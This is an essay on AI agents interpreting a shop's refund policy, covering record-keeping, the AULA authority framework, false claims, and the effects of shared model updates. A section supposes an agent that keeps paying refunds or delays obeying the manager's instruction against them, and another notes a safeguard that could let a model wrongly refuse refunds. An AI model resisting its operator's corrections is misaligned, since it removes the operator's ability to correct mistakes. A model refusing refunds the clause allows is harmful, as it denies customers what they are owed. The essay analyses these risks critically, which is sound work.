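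Some argue that a legal record needs two dates, one for when a provision applied to an act and another for the version in force when the system evaluated that act. If a buyer orders before the page changes and asks for a refund afterwards, the record would show that the old wording governed her order.

In the main chair example, however, the wording never changes. To protect those buyers, a log would also have to record how the agent interpreted the words and which model version it used. These records go beyond the two dates that Blycha and colleagues describe, and they would let the shop search for every buyer to whom the agent had applied a particular interpretation.

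AULA also deals with notice, because an agent's apparent authority can outlast its actual authority. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn* (1879), in which a man's insanity ended his agent's actual authority, but he remained liable to a trader who had no notice. When an operator withdraws an agent's authority, AULA would notify the other side's software, which would refuse to deal with the agent. A contract between the two businesses could settle who bears any loss in the meantime.

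This suits companies whose agents trade with each other all day. Someone buying a chair on her phone has no such software or contract. Blycha and colleagues accept that legislation would be needed to settle whether an entry in their registry gives notice to outsiders like her. Notice also doesn't help someone who has already paid.

One safeguard in AULA could even hurt her. It lets a machine-learning component turn an approval into a refusal or send it to a person, but not turn a refusal into an approval. This is sensible when the danger is an agent that does too much, but in a returns department refusals harm the customer, and the safeguard would let a model withhold a refund that the written clause allows. An operator could fix this by requiring the system to send such cases to a person instead of refusing them.

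People make mistakes when they review too many cases, so Blycha and colleagues include safeguards in AULA. If an agent refers too many decisions to people, AULA would narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver, and it would record each approval under a named person. Nobody has yet shown that AULA works in practice, and Blycha and colleagues list testing it as an open question.

### False and engineered claims

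Any protection for people who relied on a rule will also attract false claims from people who didn't. A customer might invent a conversation in which the company's agent promised her a refund, and an AI shopping agent could produce a thousand such claims in an afternoon.

The shop's best defence is a remedy that doesn't depend on each buyer's account. If it honours every order placed while the page was up, it needs only the order date, which it already has. Some buyers who never read the page will also benefit. If there are ten of them among the forty, the shop spends £900 on refunds for people who didn't rely on the page, but it avoids questioning the other thirty about what they were thinking when they paid.

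Paying reliance losses is much easier to exploit. If every buyer claimed that a rival would have sold her the chair for £100, when the rival's real price was £130, the shop's bill would rise from £1,400 to £2,600, and the shop would have little evidence to disprove the claims.

Claims about what the agent said are easier to check. OpenAI gives quoted text no authority over its models, so a transcript a customer pastes into the chat should not persuade the agent by itself, but the agent can look up the original conversation. If that costs £5 and a false claim costs £90, checking is worthwhile when more than one claim in eighteen is false. The customer also needs protection, because the shop controls the log. AULA would keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each exchange, which would show whether a recording produced later is genuine.

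Engineered reliance is harder to prevent. Somebody may learn that the manager forgot about these chairs and order twelve before the page changes. The shop would then have to prove what that buyer knew. The agent can make such orders less likely by telling the forty buyers that their refunds are under review, without saying that the shop made a mistake.

That discretion creates a problem with new orders. A customer who orders on Monday afternoon still trusts the page, while the agent knows that the manager may soon disown it. If the agent takes her money and says nothing, the shop can hardly apply the narrower reading to her on Tuesday. The shop should either honour her order under the old reading or stop selling the chairs until the manager replies. At ten chairs a week, a day's pause would delay one or two sales.

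### An agent that blocks its operator's corrections

Suppose the manager answers on Tuesday and tells the agent to refuse all forty refunds. An agent trained to protect reliance might keep paying them or delay following the new instruction. If it did so because it had misunderstood who relied on what, the manager would be unable to correct a harmful mistake. Operators need to be able to change what their agents do, and an agent could cite other people's reliance as a reason to resist almost any change.

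OpenAI's rules don't allow that kind of resistance. Every grant of autonomy must have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone renews it. An agent that delegates work must also make sure its sub-agents stop when ordered to. AULA goes further by enforcing a withdrawal of authority from outside the agent, so the withdrawal doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

An agent can still protect the buyers without overriding the manager. Before it acts, it can tell the manager how many people paid while the page promised refunds, what refusal would cost them and why a court might side with them. If the manager confirms the instruction, the agent stops paying. It can still decline to mislead buyers by telling them the rule never covered chairs, and say instead that the shop has decided not to pay. The manager remains free to refuse the refunds, which would not be the case if the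 agent paid out £6,000 against instructions.

But OpenAI's ban on breaking the law overrides plainly illegal orders, such as an order to refuse a lamp returned within the statutory 14 days. The case of the chairs is less clear, because the shop would be breaking a contract that a court has not yet interpreted. An agent that treated every probable breach of contract as a crime would stop obeying its operator in a large share of ordinary commercial disputes.

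This answer leaves some buyers worse off. Many people won't go to court over £150, so a manager who refuses all forty will probably keep most of the money. That is a serious problem, but giving the agent a veto would be a bad way to solve it, because the same model would use that veto in thousands of businesses, including those where it had the facts wrong. Regulators and courts can make refusal expensive without weakening anyone's control over the software. Kolt and colleagues also insist that training AI systems to follow the law is no substitute for holding the people behind them liable.

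### Judging the operator's own liability

When the agent tells the manager that a court might side with the buyers, it is assessing a claim against its own operator. It may favour the shop out of loyalty or the buyers out of sympathy, and neither side has agreed to let it judge. Kolt and colleagues raise a broader version of this worry about AI systems that help make or interpret the law that governs them.

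But an agent still has to recognise that buyers may have a claim, or it won't know to ask. Human staff do the same when they pass a complaint to the legal department without deciding who is right. The agent can give the manager the wording of the page, the dates of the orders, the conversation in which it told a buyer "yes", and its view that the shop may owe refunds. Someone with authority to commit the shop's money should then decide. The manager isn't neutral either, but a court can review the manager's decision, and the buyers know whom to sue.

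Even this limited role gives the shop a reason to prefer an agent that doesn't notice problems. If the agent writes in the log that a court would probably order refunds, a buyer's lawyer would want to see that message. A cautious operator might therefore tell the agent in the system prompt never to discuss liability, even internally.

Two proposals from Kolt and colleagues would make that harder to hide. They suggest that regulators could require AI systems to justify important decisions that might violate someone's legal rights. They also want outside researchers to have access to the system prompts operators use, with trade secrets removed if necessary. Neither proposal would guarantee an honest account, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that current methods for explaining a model's output often miss its real reasons. But a missing justification, or a prompt that forbids one, would be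 easy to spot.

### One update, a thousand shops

So far, one agent has changed its reading in one shop. Now suppose that a thousand shops use the same model, each with the same wording and forty similar buyers. A new version reads "any item" more narrowly and is confident enough to apply that reading without checking. The buyers lose £1.4 million in total, although no shop chose the change.

Shared models make this kind of error rarer but much more widespread. Suppose any model has a 5% chance of misreading the sentence. If the thousand shops used unrelated models, about fifty would get it wrong, and the number would rarely exceed seventy. If they all use one model, there is a 5% chance that all of them get it wrong, and otherwise none do. The average is the same, but with a shared model customers can't turn to a rival shop with a more generous reading.

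Operators currently get some warning that a model will change. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice that it would retire one model and 90 days' notice for another. When it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT that March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can follow its *Changelog*, which announces new models and features and links to a page of planned retirements. A shop cannot learn from any of this how a new model will interpret its returns rule.

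Changes can also happen by accident. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking in one of ChatGPT's modes, and restored the setting on 4 February. There is no evidence that this changed how the model interpreted anyone's policy. But the reduction lasted 25 days, so a customer with a 30-day right of return could have bought something before it began and returned the item during those 25 days.

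A shop could protect itself by testing a new model on old disputes before installing it. Suppose it runs its last 200 cases through both versions and they disagree on six. The manager reads those six, decides them, and rewords the rule so that the next model has less to interpret. Guo and Wolfe built comparable tests for OpenAI's own rules, but only the shop has its customers' cases. Small shops probably won't do this unless the agent's vendor does it for them.

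Developers can limit the damage by releasing a new version to a few customers first and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because its monitoring found an increase in flagged content. That kind of monitoring wouldn't detect a more restrictive reading of returns policies, since a polite refusal looks harmless. The shops would have to watch for a sudden rise in refusals and report it.

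One advantage of a shared mistake is that the developer can correct it everywhere at once, but this only fixes decisions the agents have yet to make. Each shop must still find the buyers it refused in the meantime, and a shop that kept no record of how its agent read the rule won't know whom to write to.
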